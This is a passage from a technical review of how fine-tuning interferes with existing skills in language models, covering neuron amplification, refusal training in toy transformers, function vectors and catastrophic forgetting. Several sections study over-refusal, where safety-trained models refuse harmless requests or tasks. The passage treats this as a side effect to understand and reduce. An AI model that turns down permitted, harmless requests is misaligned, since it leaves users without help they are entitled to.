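The size of the increase therefore probably explains part of the difference between the two main experiments. Akhtar raised the neurons' outputs by 150% in one step. Prakash and colleagues don't report how far their weights moved, but they trained for at most 50 steps and used validation accuracy to choose which version to keep, which would tend to rule out strengthening far past the useful point. The models also differ, and a 2019-era model that is very poor at arithmetic may respond to amplification differently from a recent chat model.

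The benchmarks could also have missed some harm. In a LoRA run with a high learning rate, the mathematics accuracy of OLMo 2 7B fell from 73.9% to 44.2%, even though it was training on mathematics. Its scores on both parts of MMLU and on TriviaQA rose slightly, and TruthfulQA fell by only 2.1 points. A model can evidently lose much of its ability to write out a correct solution while its scores on these tests barely change. A decline in poetry might not lower these scores either, so the results of the two experiments may conflict less than they seem to.

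### Activations outside their normal range

A multiplier of 2.5 may also push neurons to values that later layers never received in training. If so, the loss in poetry could be a side effect of the multiplier and only weak evidence about fine-tuning, where later layers can adjust as a pathway grows stronger.

Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) provide a partial test in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, because they set neurons to values that occur naturally. They measured how often each neuron was active in each of 18 languages and selected neurons whose activity was concentrated in a few of them. For each selected neuron, they averaged its activation over each sentence in its language and took the highest average. They then fixed the neuron at that value while the model answered questions in the same language or another.

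Average accuracy on a commonsense reasoning test changed by −0.8 to +1.3 points across six models when the questions were in the language associated with the neurons, but fell by 3.4 to 7.2 points when they were in a different language. Interference can therefore occur even when no single neuron exceeds its usual range. The combination of neuron value and input language was still unusual, since a value that is normal for a French neuron in a French sentence may be abnormal in an Indonesian one.

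Fixing a neuron's output at a high value is also more likely to cause interference than multiplying it, because it makes the neuron active even on inputs where it would otherwise be silent. Multiplying a silent neuron's output leaves it silent. In the strength-and-gate model, fixing the output amounts to opening the gate. When Rahmanisa and colleagues compared the same answer in two languages, activating one language's neurons shifted probability towards that language's version in about 92% of cases, as expected.

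They also tried amplifying less specific neurons, which were active in every sentence of a language but often in other languages too. This generally lowered performance even on questions in the neurons' own language. The result is consistent with selectivity being important, but this group was also larger, so the number of amplified neurons could explain some of the loss.

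## Two copying tasks in a small transformer

The amplification experiments changed the strength of a few components and left the rest of the network unchanged. Bruijns and colleagues instead varied the network's internal organisation by training two groups of small transformers on the same two copying tasks with different schedules, which produced different circuits. They then gave both groups the same refusal training. The networks are small enough that researchers can trace how each one handles the two tasks.

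### The tasks and the two schedules

Each input contains four solved examples followed by one unsolved string. Each example is a string of five symbols, then a colon and a label, such as "kqzbn:k". In the copy-first task, the label is the string's first symbol, so the correct label for a final "jaegm:" is j. In the copy-last task, the label is the last symbol, so the correct label is m. The input doesn't name the task, so the model has to infer the rule from the four examples.

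The transformers have two layers, with four attention heads per layer, and trained for 120 passes over 20,000 sequences. The balanced group trained on the two tasks equally often throughout. The imbalanced group started with 90% copy-last and 10% copy-first, then moved gradually to a 50:50 mix.

All 100 runs with the imbalanced schedule learned to solve new sequences, but only 22 of the 100 balanced runs reached 90% accuracy on them. The other 78 fitted their training data but got about half of the new sequences right, because they guessed between the first and the last symbol. Memorising the training set can't be the whole reason for these failures, because when Bruijns and colleagues supplied new sequences in every pass, none of the 20 balanced runs succeeded, while 19 of the 20 imbalanced runs did.

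Models also learned both tasks from a constant 15:85 or 85:15 mix, though more slowly, and later showed less spillover, so the gradual shift isn't essential either. The common factor seems to be that an uneven mix makes a model learn one task before the other, while the successful balanced models learned both at about the same time.

### Teaching the models to refuse one task

In the refusal training, 90% of the sequences came from the task the model should refuse, with a special refusal token in place of the right symbol. The other 10% came from the task it should keep, with the normal answers. The models went through 20,000 new sequences three times, at a thirtieth of the original learning rate. Bruijns and colleagues included only models that had mastered both tasks, so they compared 22 balanced models with 100 imbalanced ones.

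Both groups learned to refuse the intended task. The imbalanced models rarely refused the other task at any point in training. The balanced models often refused it early in training, and their accuracy on it fell and then recovered. The pattern was the same whichever task the models had to refuse, and whether the imbalanced schedule had started with copy-last or copy-first. The paper plots these rates as curves and gives no figures for the peaks.

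Researchers call it over-refusal when a safety-trained chatbot turns down a harmless request. The balanced models show a simple version of this: they extend the trained refusal to another task, even though the fine-tuning data included correct answers for that task.

Those correct answers probably took effect too late to prevent it. As in the worked example, they push against refusal only in proportion to its probability, which is close to zero when the refusal training starts.

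Examples of the kept task can correct the problem only if the model can tell the tasks apart. A model that couldn't would minimise its loss on this data by giving refusal a 90% probability on every input, which would make refusal its most likely output on both tasks. The balanced models recovered, so they must have learned to make refusal depend on the task.

### One circuit or two

To find out why the groups differed, Bruijns and colleagues examined the models from before refusal training. They first replaced the output of the second layer's attention heads with its average. In the balanced models, accuracy fell to 51.9% on copy-first and 42.9% on copy-last, so both tasks depended on that attention. Picking at random between the first and last symbol would score about 50%, so the ablated models could probably still identify the two candidates but not select the one the examples indicated.

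In the imbalanced models, the same ablation reduced copy-first accuracy to 2.06% and left copy-last at 99.1%. The copy-first score is much worse than guessing between the two symbols, which suggests that these models copy the last symbol by default and need second-layer attention to copy the first. This fits their early training, when they gave most of the probability to the last symbol even on copy-first inputs.

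For a more detailed picture, Bruijns and colleagues used activation patching. They made a corrupted version of each input by relabelling the four examples according to the other rule. The models then followed that rule, so they gave the original answer less than 4% of the time. The researchers restored one activation at a time from the original run and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back. These activations included the keys in second-layer attention, which help determine which earlier positions the heads read from, and the input to the second layer's MLP block.

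| Restored activation | Balanced, copy-first | Balanced, copy-last | Imbalanced, copy-first | Imbalanced, copy-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention keys | 99.8% | 99.3% | 81.2% | 39.0% |
| MLP input | 0.2% | 0.1% | 54.9% | 89.3% |

The balanced models used a single route for both tasks. The imbalanced models sent copy-first mainly through the attention keys and copy-last mainly through the MLP block, but this separation was incomplete and varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 21 to 37 percentage points.

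The internal vectors of the balanced and imbalanced models differed in a similar way. At the position where the model gives its answer, the vectors for the two tasks pointed in almost the same direction in the balanced models but were nearly at right angles in the imbalanced ones. A linear probe could reliably tell the tasks apart only in the imbalanced models.

Since the balanced models solved both tasks almost perfectly, they must have used the rule somewhere. They probably used it to choose which symbol to read, leaving little trace of the rule in the vector that carried the chosen symbol. A refusal response that depends on this vector would have a gate almost as open on the kept task as on the refused one. During refusal training, the two tasks' vectors gradually moved apart, which would have made the gate more selective. Bruijns and colleagues suggest that developers could monitor the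 angle between related tasks during fine-tuning as an early warning of side effects.

### Where refusal attaches

Bruijns and colleagues then used patching on the models that had learned to refuse. They took an input from the refused task, relabelled its examples so that it belonged to the kept task, and copied activations from the run on the original input into the run on the relabelled one. In the balanced models, copying the attention keys made the model refuse, while copying the MLP input had no effect. In the imbalanced models, the keys, the MLP input and the values (which determine what attention copies) all contributed. The researchers conclude that refusal training reuses the components that mattered most for the original tasks.

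This experiment shows what refusal depends on, but not which weights the training changed. The keys carry information about the rule, so copying them could make a model treat the input as the refused task even if training had changed only weights in later parts of the network. Restoring the original weights of one component at a time would test this more directly.

The main finding doesn't depend on that detail. Both groups could do both tasks before refusal training and received the same refusal data, so the difference in spillover came from internal differences that pretraining had produced. Shared circuitry is the most likely cause, though the schedules could have produced other differences.

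A wider set of runs gives some support to this explanation. Bruijns and colleagues varied settings such as learning rate and network width, and measured specialisation by how unequally ablating each component affected the two tasks. In two-layer models, the correlation between specialisation and peak over-refusal was −0.70. A few balanced models happened to develop specialised components and also refused the kept task less, which helps separate the effect of specialisation from that of the training schedule.

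In four-layer models the correlation was only −0.21, so specialisation accounted for about 4% of the variation in over-refusal, compared with 49% in the two-layer models. Deeper networks may divide the tasks in ways that ablating whole blocks doesn't detect, or sharing may matter less in them. Either way, the finding may not hold for models with dozens of layers.

The selection of the 22 balanced models is a smaller concern. They may be unusual, since most runs with that schedule failed. But including the failures would have made the comparison less informative, because a model that can't distinguish the tasks would refuse both for that reason alone.

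### Rules in an invented language

A second experiment used a small artificial language whose sentences describe people by name, job, pet and so on. Five rules connect these features; for example, anyone called Alice must be a builder. Four-layer transformers first learned from a mixture of sentences that followed the rules and broke them. In the balanced group, 40% of the sentences broke the rules throughout. In the imbalanced group, that share rose from 5% to 80%, with the same average. Both groups then trained only on sentences that followed the rules.

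After this fine-tuning, neither group of models broke the rules much when generating sentences freely. But when Bruijns and colleagues gave the models unfinished sentences that triggered a rule, such as one that named Alice and stopped just before her job, the balanced models gave a higher probability to rule-breaking completions than the imbalanced models did. The imbalanced models relied more on first-layer attention to the triggering word, and blocking that attention made them break the rules more often.

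Results from other training schedules suggest that the benefit came from the order of the data rather than from the imbalance itself. Models that started with 80% rule-breaking sentences and ended with 5% did as badly after fine-tuning as models that had 80% throughout, even though they had broken fewer rules than the imbalanced group just before fine-tuning. The rule-following sentences therefore had to come first, whereas either task could come first in the copying experiment. The language experiment also measures how thoroughly fine-tuning removes an unwanted habit, not whether a new behaviour spreads to another task. It is therefore stronger evidence that pretraining affects later fine-tuning than that shared circuits cause spillover.

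### Over-refusal in larger models

Full-sized language models show a similar early spread of refusal. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Afterwards the models rejected more than 20% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a python process". In the smallest model, the probability of refusing a plain question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training, even though refusals made up only about 5% of the data. The 10% figure comes from a single example prompt.

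Their explanation is that training on one prompt changes the answer to another roughly in proportion to a similarity score based on the two prompts' gradients. This score has much the same role as the gates in the worked example. If only the strength of pathway A can change, the corresponding score between an A-input and a B-input is the product of A's two gates, 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. With a perfectly selective gate, it would be zero. In the real models, the similarity score between harmful prompts and harmless but dangerous-sounding ones was high and stayed fairly stable throughout fine-tuning.

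Before the refusal training, the researchers also trained the earlier layers to represent the two kinds of prompt differently. This reduced over-refusal, and the models still rejected harmful requests. One of the five over-refusal test sets consists of the same 250 harmless prompts used to train this separation, so the results on the other four are stronger evidence. This experiment is the closest parallel in large models to the copying result, because the researchers changed the overlap before fine-tuning and then observed less spillover.

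Correct examples of harmless prompts don't necessarily solve the problem, as Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain. They consider how a training step on harmful prompts affects a harmless prompt that resembles them. For a small learning rate η, the change is approximately

change in [log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer)] ≈ η × (g_refusal − g_helpful) · g_harmful

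g_refusal and g_helpful are the gradients for a refusal and a helpful answer to the harmless prompt, and g_harmful is the combined gradient from the harmful examples. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, g_harmful was more similar to g_refusal than to g_helpful, so training on harmful prompts also tended to favour refusing the harmless one. The harmful examples had similar gradients to one another, so their effects could add up. In plots of the model's internal vectors, harmful and harmless prompts were distinguishable at layer 13 but overlapped increasingly in later layers. Two-dimensional plots can hide differences that the model still uses, so the gradient measurements are stronger evidence.

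The overlap can come from ordinary wording. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the explicitly harmful words from harmful training examples. They found that the harmless queries a model refused were closer to the remaining text, in the model's internal vectors, than the harmless queries it answered were.

In a large model, however, over-refusal may come from several task-specific overlaps rather than a single shared route like the one in the balanced copying models. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) examined Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks, including translating text with sensitive phrasing. The model's representations of wrongly refused requests lay among those of other requests for the same task, and the direction associated with wrongful refusal differed from task to task.

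Evidence from larger models also suggests that ordinary tests can miss differences left by pretraining. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made several copies of a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model and finished pretraining each on a different 500 million tokens of text. After the same instruction tuning, the copy that finished on web text and the copy that finished on safety-related text refused harmful requests about equally often. The same further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and 24.0 in the safety-text copy.

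The safety text protected refusal only if it came last, but in the invented language the earliest data had the lasting effect, so no simple rule about order covers both results. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* found that a model's performance just after it learns a skill doesn't reliably predict how much of the skill survives later fine-tuning. These two comparisons concern behaviour, so they don't show whether shared circuits were responsible.

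### A wrong pathway or a shared one

The balanced copying models don't quite fit the worked example, in which an old pathway loses to a separate one that has become too strong. They use one pathway for both tasks, and refusal training attaches a new answer to it. The refusal token and the symbol that the model would otherwise copy compete only at the output. The imbalanced models come closer to having two separate pathways, and their refusals were mostly limited to the inputs they should refuse.

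It is also uncertain whether the balanced models could still do the kept task while they were refusing it. Bruijns and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to refusals rather than to copying the wrong symbol, which suggests overshadowing. The later recovery is weaker evidence, because the models could have relearned the task from correct examples still in the training data. A simple removal test would block the refusal token when over-refusal peaks and check whether the right symbol becomes the top prediction.

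## Instruction tuning in sequence: the old task is outcompeted

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained four chat models with billions of parameters on one task after another and tracked their scores on unrelated tests. Many scores fell, but the researchers reversed part of the loss by subtracting the newest task's function vector, a sum of average attention-head outputs that represents the task. They conclude that the function for an old task is "not overwritten but is instead overshadowed by newly introduced functions".

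### How to extract a function vector

A language model can often work out a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", it continues with "slow", although the prompt doesn't mention opposites. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that a small number of attention heads carry the information about which task the examples show.

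To find these heads, the researchers start with prompts that the model answers correctly. For each head, they average its output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffle the answers within the prompts, so that "hot" might come with "small" and the examples no longer show a consistent task. While the model processes a shuffled prompt, they replace one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measure

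causal effect = p(right answer with the head replaced) − p(right answer without the replacement)

A large effect means that this head alone supplies much of the missing information about the task. The researchers average the effect over many prompts and tasks, select the heads with the highest averages, and sum what those heads typically output on the task of interest:

function vector of task T = Σ (average output of head on T), over the selected heads

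An experimenter can add this sum to the residual stream or subtract it. Jiang and colleagues used the top ten heads. In Llama 2 7B, one of their four models, all ten were in the middle layers.

Todd and colleagues tested the vectors on six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, using only questions that the model could answer after seeing ten solved examples. Without examples, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J answered 5.5% of these questions correctly. Adding the task's vector about a third of the way through the layers raised this to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the score rose from 8.2% to 83.8%.

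Adding a function vector can also make a model perform a different task from the one specified in its input. In one test, GPT-J had to complete the sentence "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", with a real word in place of x. It produced the word's antonym 2.4% of the time, but 52.7% of the time when Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector. The weights were unchanged, so a strong signal for the wrong task can determine the output even when the text clearly specifies another task.

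The vectors had much less effect in late layers. Todd and colleagues take this to mean that a function vector triggers computations in later layers that perform the task, rather than performing the task itself.

### Inferring a task and carrying it out

Jiang and colleagues build their account of forgetting on this difference between triggering a task and performing it. In simplified form, they write the probability of answer y to input x as a sum over possible tasks θ:

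P(y | x) = Σ_θ P(y | θ, x) × P(θ | x)

P(θ | x) describes how strongly the input x leads the model to task θ (task inference). P(y | θ, x) describes how likely the model is to answer y once it is performing that task (execution). The function vector is a measurable stand-in for θ. The formula is an interpretation of the network, which doesn't literally keep a list of task probabilities.

As with overshadowing and damage, a test score alone can't show whether a model has become worse at inferring the task or at carrying it out. Suppose a model infers the right task 90% of the time, answers correctly in 80% of those cases, and is always wrong otherwise. Its accuracy is 72%. Accuracy would fall to about 40% if the model inferred the right task only 50% of the time, or if it answered correctly in only 44% of the cases where it inferred the right task.

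The probabilities of all tasks add up to one. Fine-tuning that makes the new task more likely on every input therefore makes the old task less likely, even if the model can still perform the old task as well as before.

According to Jiang and colleagues, forgetting comes mainly from changes in inference, while execution stays largely intact. They credit an earlier version of this idea, the task-inference hypothesis, to Kotha and colleagues (2024). Palit and colleagues cite that work as evidence that a different prompt can restore a lost capability. *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* (2024), a forerunner of Jiang and colleagues' study, also found that models tend to lose the ability to follow instructions rather than their knowledge of the world.

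### Five tasks in a row

The four models were the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Jiang and colleagues trained them on sequences of five tasks from SuperNI, a collection of language tasks with written instructions. Each task had 1,000 examples, and training went through them ten times. The researchers used LoRA at rank 8, adding new matrices for each task and keeping the earlier ones fixed. The training prompts contained an instruction and an input, but no solved examples.

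The main results cover three sequences. The first has five sentiment tasks, such as judging whether a product review is positive, the second has five summarization tasks, and the third mixes classification with text generation. After training, the researchers tested the models on HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage), CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), Alpaca (general instructions) and an object-counting test. They cut each test to 190 items to save time.

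The table shows the change in the average score on these four tests, in points, for prompts with no solved examples. The change for prompts with five is in brackets.

| Model | After sentiment tasks | After summarization tasks | After mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −4.5 (−19.6) | −3.3 (−9.5) | −3.4 (−12.9) |
| Llama 3 8B | −5.2 (−8.6) | −10.7 (−16.3) | −10.2 (−12.8) |
| Mistral 7B | −0.7 (−5.9) | −5.2 (−12.7) | −1.2 (−8.3) |
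| Llama 2 13B | +2.4 (−4.9) | −5.1 (−12.2) | +4.7 (−4.7) |

Training sometimes helped. Llama 2 13B did better without examples after two of the three sequences, and some individual scores rose much more. After a further sequence of generation tasks, Mistral's object-counting score without examples rose from 5.0 to 52.1. The original model had scored 37.9 with five examples, so it could already count objects fairly well. The score measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer, so training on short answers probably taught the model to reply in a form that scores well.

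A change in answer style can lower a score in the same way. *SEFE* (Chen et al., 2025), which studies models trained on a series of multimodal tasks, calls this "superficial" forgetting and distinguishes it from "essential" forgetting, the loss of knowledge. Jiang and colleagues report scores but not the wrong answers, which could have helped show why the scores fell. A sentiment-trained model that answers a HellaSwag question with "positive" is clearly doing the new task instead of the old one, while a model that picks an implausible continuation may have lost some of the old skill.

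Jiang and colleagues conclude that generation tasks cause more forgetting than classification tasks. The table supports this for three of the models, but Llama 2 7B lost about twice as much in-context performance after the sentiment classification tasks as after the summarization tasks. The choice of tasks within each type also mattered. The five sentiment tasks lowered Llama 2 7B's in-context average by 19.6 points, while a more varied classification sequence lowered it by only 1.0. But a varied generation sequence lowered in-context scores more than the five summarization tasks did in all three models trained on both.

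Some losses also reversed during training. While Llama 2 7B was learning the summarization tasks, its object-counting score fell to 67% of the original after the second task, then rose to 122% two tasks later. None of the training tasks involved counting objects, so the model probably hadn't lost the ability when its score dropped.

### Adding the old task and subtracting the new one

Jiang and colleagues then tested two interventions on the fine-tuned models. In the first, they extracted a function vector for each test from the original model and added it to the fine-tuned model's residual stream. This raised Llama 2 7B's HellaSwag score by 7.3 points on average during the summarization sequence. In the second, they subtracted the function vector for the task the model had just learned while it answered HellaSwag questions. At the end of the sentiment sequence, this raised the score from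 39.5 to 49.1, or about 18 more correct answers out of 190.

Subtracting the sentiment vector gives better evidence for overshadowing than adding the old task's vector. Adding the old vector bypasses task inference, so a gain suggests that the model can still execute the old task but doesn't show why it had stopped inferring it. The new task might be overriding the old one, or training might have damaged the heads that recognize the old one. The sentiment vector contains no instructions for HellaSwag, so subtracting it can help only if the model still has at least part of the old skill and something in the sentiment vector was interfering.

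The gain from adding a vector is also harder to interpret because adding one can help a model that has forgotten nothing. It did in Todd and colleagues' experiments, and Jiang and colleagues saw large gains on several tasks when they added vectors to the original Llama 2 7B. Part of the 7.3-point gain may therefore come from ordinary help with the task rather than recovery of a lost ability. As with the worked example's removal test, a fair comparison would apply the same change to the original model and run the same test.

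The researchers also tried adding the old vector at five layers and reported the best result, which exaggerates the benefit. If five useless interventions changed the score randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of them would show an average gain of about 3.5 points. Choosing the layer on one set of questions and measuring the gain on another would remove this bias.

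Neither intervention was compared with a random-vector control on the fine-tuned models. Random vectors had a negligible effect on the original model, which makes it less likely that just any disturbance would have worked. But a fine-tuned model may respond differently, especially if training has left it overly biased toward a few answers.

The recovered score of 49.1 is still almost 9 points below the 57.9 that Llama 2 7B originally scored on HellaSwag without examples. The share recovered is uncertain because the starting score of 39.5 doesn't match the 47.4 that the paper's main results give for the same model after the same sequence. The remaining gap could be damage, or the subtraction could have missed part of the new pathway. Jiang and colleagues used only ten heads for their vector, while Todd and colleagues used 20 for Llama 2 7B, so Jiang and colleagues' vector may leave out some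 of the signal for the new task.

The training method may also have favoured overshadowing. LoRA changed only the attention heads' query and value matrices. The MLP blocks kept their original weights, so training couldn't directly damage any part of an old skill that they carry out. If much of the execution step happens in those blocks, it was likely to stay intact. Full fine-tuning might give a different result.

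It is also unclear how far the finding applies to newer models. The most recent of the four dates from 2024, and the largest has 13 billion parameters. Even among these four, the same training sequence could improve one model's average and lower another's.

### The larger loss of in-context learning

All four models lost more when the prompt contained solved examples, whichever sequence they had learned. Across the three main sequences, the largest loss on any single test was on HellaSwag after sentiment training. Without examples, Llama 2 7B fell from 57.89 to 47.37. With five examples, it fell from 58.95 to 24.21, about the score expected from guessing among HellaSwag's four options.

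The fine-tuned model did much worse with solved examples than without them. This is hard to explain with an account based on task inference, because solved examples should make the right task easier to infer and so protect against this kind of forgetting.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that training overfits the step where the model infers the task from examples, so that examples now lead it towards the new task's function vector. This would be overshadowing, with examples triggering the wrong pathway particularly strongly. Solved examples also resemble sentiment training, since both involve a series of inputs with short answers.

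Fine-tuning may instead have damaged the models' ability to infer the task from examples. The training prompts contained no solved examples, so nothing rewarded the models for continuing to use them, and LoRA was changing the attention heads, which read the examples. A model could then still be able to perform HellaSwag even though its attention heads no longer reliably identified the task from examples. In the formula, P(θ | x) would have changed and P(y | θ, x) would not, but the cause would be damage rather than competition. Subtracting the sentiment vector on prompts with five examples, and checking how much of the 35-point loss is recovered, would help separate the two explanations.

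### What function vectors predict

Jiang and colleagues also used function vectors to track forgetting without intervening. After each training task, they re-extracted the vector for an old task and calculated its cosine similarity to the original. Scores on the old task generally fell as the similarity fell and rose when it recovered. For HellaSwag during the summarization sequence, similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in Llama 2 7B's score, though a single sequence has only a few stages to compare.

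They then collected 40 measurements per test from different models, sequences and stages. Function-vector similarity tracked performance on HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and Alpaca, but not on object counting, where there was little forgetting to explain. The distance the weights had moved and the similarity of the model's last-layer vectors both tracked performance less closely.

This correlation fits either explanation of forgetting. An old task's vector could change because a new signal mixes with it, or because the heads no longer produce the old signal properly. *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026) takes the second view and treats a large change as a possible sign that training has damaged or erased the circuit. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the search for important heads after each summarization task, the list changed only slowly, and three heads stayed on it throughout. The model evidently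 still used many of the same heads to represent tasks, though their outputs had changed.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the vectors of the old and new tasks before each round of training. The less similar the two vectors were, the more the model forgot the old task. The similarity of last-layer vectors showed no such pattern. Jiang and colleagues suggest that dissimilar tasks introduce more new functions, which makes the right one harder to find. The pattern is tentative because it rests on heat maps for one model on two sequences, without a correlation coefficient.

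This may be compatible with the expectation that similar tasks interfere most, because two tasks can have similar inputs and still require different functions. Finding a synonym and finding an antonym both start from a single word, so a pathway for one could easily become active on inputs meant for the other. This would do little damage if the two tasks didn't require different answers. Interference may therefore be worst when inputs are similar and functions differ, which would also agree with Masip and colleagues' finding that forgetting is greatest when a new task uses old features in a conflicting way. Testing this would require measuring the similarity of both inputs and functions for the same pairs of tasks.

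### Training with the task signals held in place

If forgetting comes from changes in task inference, keeping the task signals stable should reduce it. Jiang and colleagues added two penalties to the usual training loss:

loss = −log P(y | x) + α₁ × Σ ‖h_before(x) − h_now(x)‖² + α₂ × KL(P_now ‖ P_guided)

The first penalty, summed over the ten function-vector heads, grows as a head's output on a training input, h_now, moves away from its output on the same input before training on the current task, h_before. This makes training less likely to fit the new task by changing the model's task signals.

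The second penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. P_now is the current model's prediction, and P_guided is the prediction the model made before training on this task, when the researchers add the new task's function vector at layer 9. The penalty encourages the model to learn the new task through a function it already has. The weights α₁ and α₂ were 1 and 0.08.

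The method worked best on in-context learning. On a larger set of general tests, the original Llama 2 7B averaged 54.4 with five examples in the prompt. Ordinary sequential LoRA training on the sentiment tasks reduced this to 27.7, but with the penalties it fell only to 53.2. The average without examples also stayed almost exactly at its original level, and the score on the sentiment tasks rose from 83.8 to 85.5. Across the training methods and sequences tested on this model, Jiang and colleagues report average gains of 5.4 points without examples and 17.5 with them.

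Some individual gains are uncertain. For the summarization sequence, the paper lists the in-context improvement over ordinary LoRA as 25.3 points in one comparison and 19.0 in another, apparently for the same setting.

The penalties can also make it harder to learn new tasks. The largest drop occurred when the researchers combined them with elastic weight consolidation, a method that discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. On TRACE, a benchmark that includes question answering, programming and mathematics, the average score on the trained tasks fell by 8.8 points, from 54.2. Because the penalties hold the signals in place, they can also prevent useful side effects. The mixed sequence raised Mistral's general score without examples from 47.6 to 49.8, but with the penalties the score ended at 47.4.

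The method's success suggests that changes in or around the ten heads cause much of the forgetting, especially of in-context learning. It doesn't show that the old task was overshadowed, because a penalty that keeps the heads' outputs stable would protect them from both damage and a competing signal.

Jiang and colleagues tried a simpler method, averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, which partly reverses whatever training did. After the sentiment sequence, averaging recovered 16.6 of the 26.7 points of in-context performance that Llama 2 7B had lost, while the penalties recovered 25.5. Averaging often preserved less of the general abilities than the penalties did, but in several settings it did better on the trained tasks. Because it both weakens a new pathway and restores altered components, its success is compatible with either explanation.

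### Other ways to find the task signal

Later work suggests that sets of heads other than the ten chosen by causal effect can also represent a task. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads by how far their outputs on a task depart from what their average behaviour would predict. Its selections were fairly stable, with 7 to 10 of the ten heads reappearing when the prompts changed. But in one comparison, only two of the ten were also among those chosen by causal effect. If different sets of heads can carry information about the same task, subtracting one set may leave much of that information behind, which could explain part of the incomplete recovery on HellaSwag.

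Function vectors may also depend on how the prompt presents the task. Jiang and colleagues extracted theirs from solved examples, whereas the fine-tuning prompts used written instructions. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the extraction method to other kinds of prompts. Repeating the subtraction experiment with vectors extracted from instructions would show whether the example-based vectors missed part of the new pathway.

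Longer training may also damage a skill that was at first only overshadowed. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small network on sequences that left out some rules of an artificial grammar, then retrained it on the full grammar. After a moderate amount of fine-tuning, the network relearned most of the missing rules much faster than a new network learned them, but this advantage disappeared after much longer fine-tuning. Fast relearning is weak evidence that a skill is intact, but its disappearance suggests that the longer training had worn away something useful.

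## When training damages the old circuit itself

Jiang and colleagues trained with LoRA, which may have made overshadowing more likely because it left most of each model's weights unchanged. Full fine-tuning can also change the weights that an old skill depends on.

Researchers who argue that training damages the old circuit seldom run a removal test. More often, they protect part of the model during training and measure how much of the old skill remains. As with the penalties that Jiang and colleagues added, if the skill is preserved, the protection could have either prevented damage or kept a competing pathway weak.

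### Tasks that share components

Li, Sen and colleagues (*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, 2026) fully fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to Llama 2 with 7 billion. They used two datasets each for sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation, and tested each fine-tuned model on the other tasks. If training damages shared parts, fine-tuning on one task should hurt performance on another more when the two tasks rely on more of the same components.

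To find those components, Li and colleagues used edge attribution patching. Ordinary activation patching needs a separate run for every connection, or edge, that it tests. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the edges together. For an edge from component u to component v,

score = | average of (gradient at v's input · change in v's input when u is corrupted) |

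The gradient measures how much the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer, in logits, changes when v's input changes slightly. The researchers made corrupted inputs by hiding the decisive words, such as "tedious" in "a sometimes tedious film". Suppose the lead grows by 0.5 for each unit that v's input moves in some direction, and corrupting u moves v's input 2 units the other way. The score is then 1. This is an estimate because it assumes that the lead changes in proportion to the change in v's input.

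Li and colleagues kept the 400 highest-scoring edges for each task and checked them with ordinary patching. Corrupting these edges reduced performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. The method evidently picks out important edges, but the drop from corrupting random ones suggests that many others matter too.

Training on one kind of task generally lowered scores on the other kinds. Li and colleagues report that scores fell more when overlap was greater in all four models, with a correlation of 0.5 for GPT-2 Small. Their published figures support this for only two of the models. Across the 24 pairs of unlike tasks, the rank correlation is about 0.6 for Qwen2-0.5B and 0.4 for Llama-3.2-1B, but about zero for GPT-2 Small and −0.2 for Llama 2 7B.

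Performance can also rise or fall with about the same amount of overlap. In Llama-3.2-1B, the question-answering dataset CoQA shared 30.75% of its top edges with another question-answering dataset and 30.5% with a set of Yelp reviews. Training on the other question-answering dataset nearly tripled the CoQA score, while training on the reviews cut it by 53%. Overlap seems to do harm only when the two tasks use the shared parts in conflicting ways, as Masip and colleagues also found.

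In Llama-3.2-1B, the training task predicted the loss better than overlap did. All eight pairs that began with sentiment training lost between 53% and 99%, while none of the other 16 lost more than 30%. The sentiment-trained models may have kept replying with sentiment labels, which would lower their scores even if their other skills were intact.

Li and colleagues also tested this more directly by freezing the components that two tasks share and fine-tuning the rest. In all nine comparisons, on two models, the score on the other task was 2% to 84% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. These are relative gains, so they don't show how much of the loss the freezing prevented. For example, the paper reports a 78% gain for one sentiment-to-translation comparison, but it doesn't identify the datasets in these comparisons. After training on one set of sentiment data, Qwen2-0.5B kept 12% of its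 original score on a translation test, and a 78% gain would bring that to 21%. After training on the other sentiment set it kept 61%, and the same gain would more than restore the original score.

Freezing the shared parts would also have stopped training from strengthening them for the new task, and it may have slowed learning. The paper has no control that froze the same number of randomly chosen components, which would help rule out slower learning. The result therefore fits both explanations.

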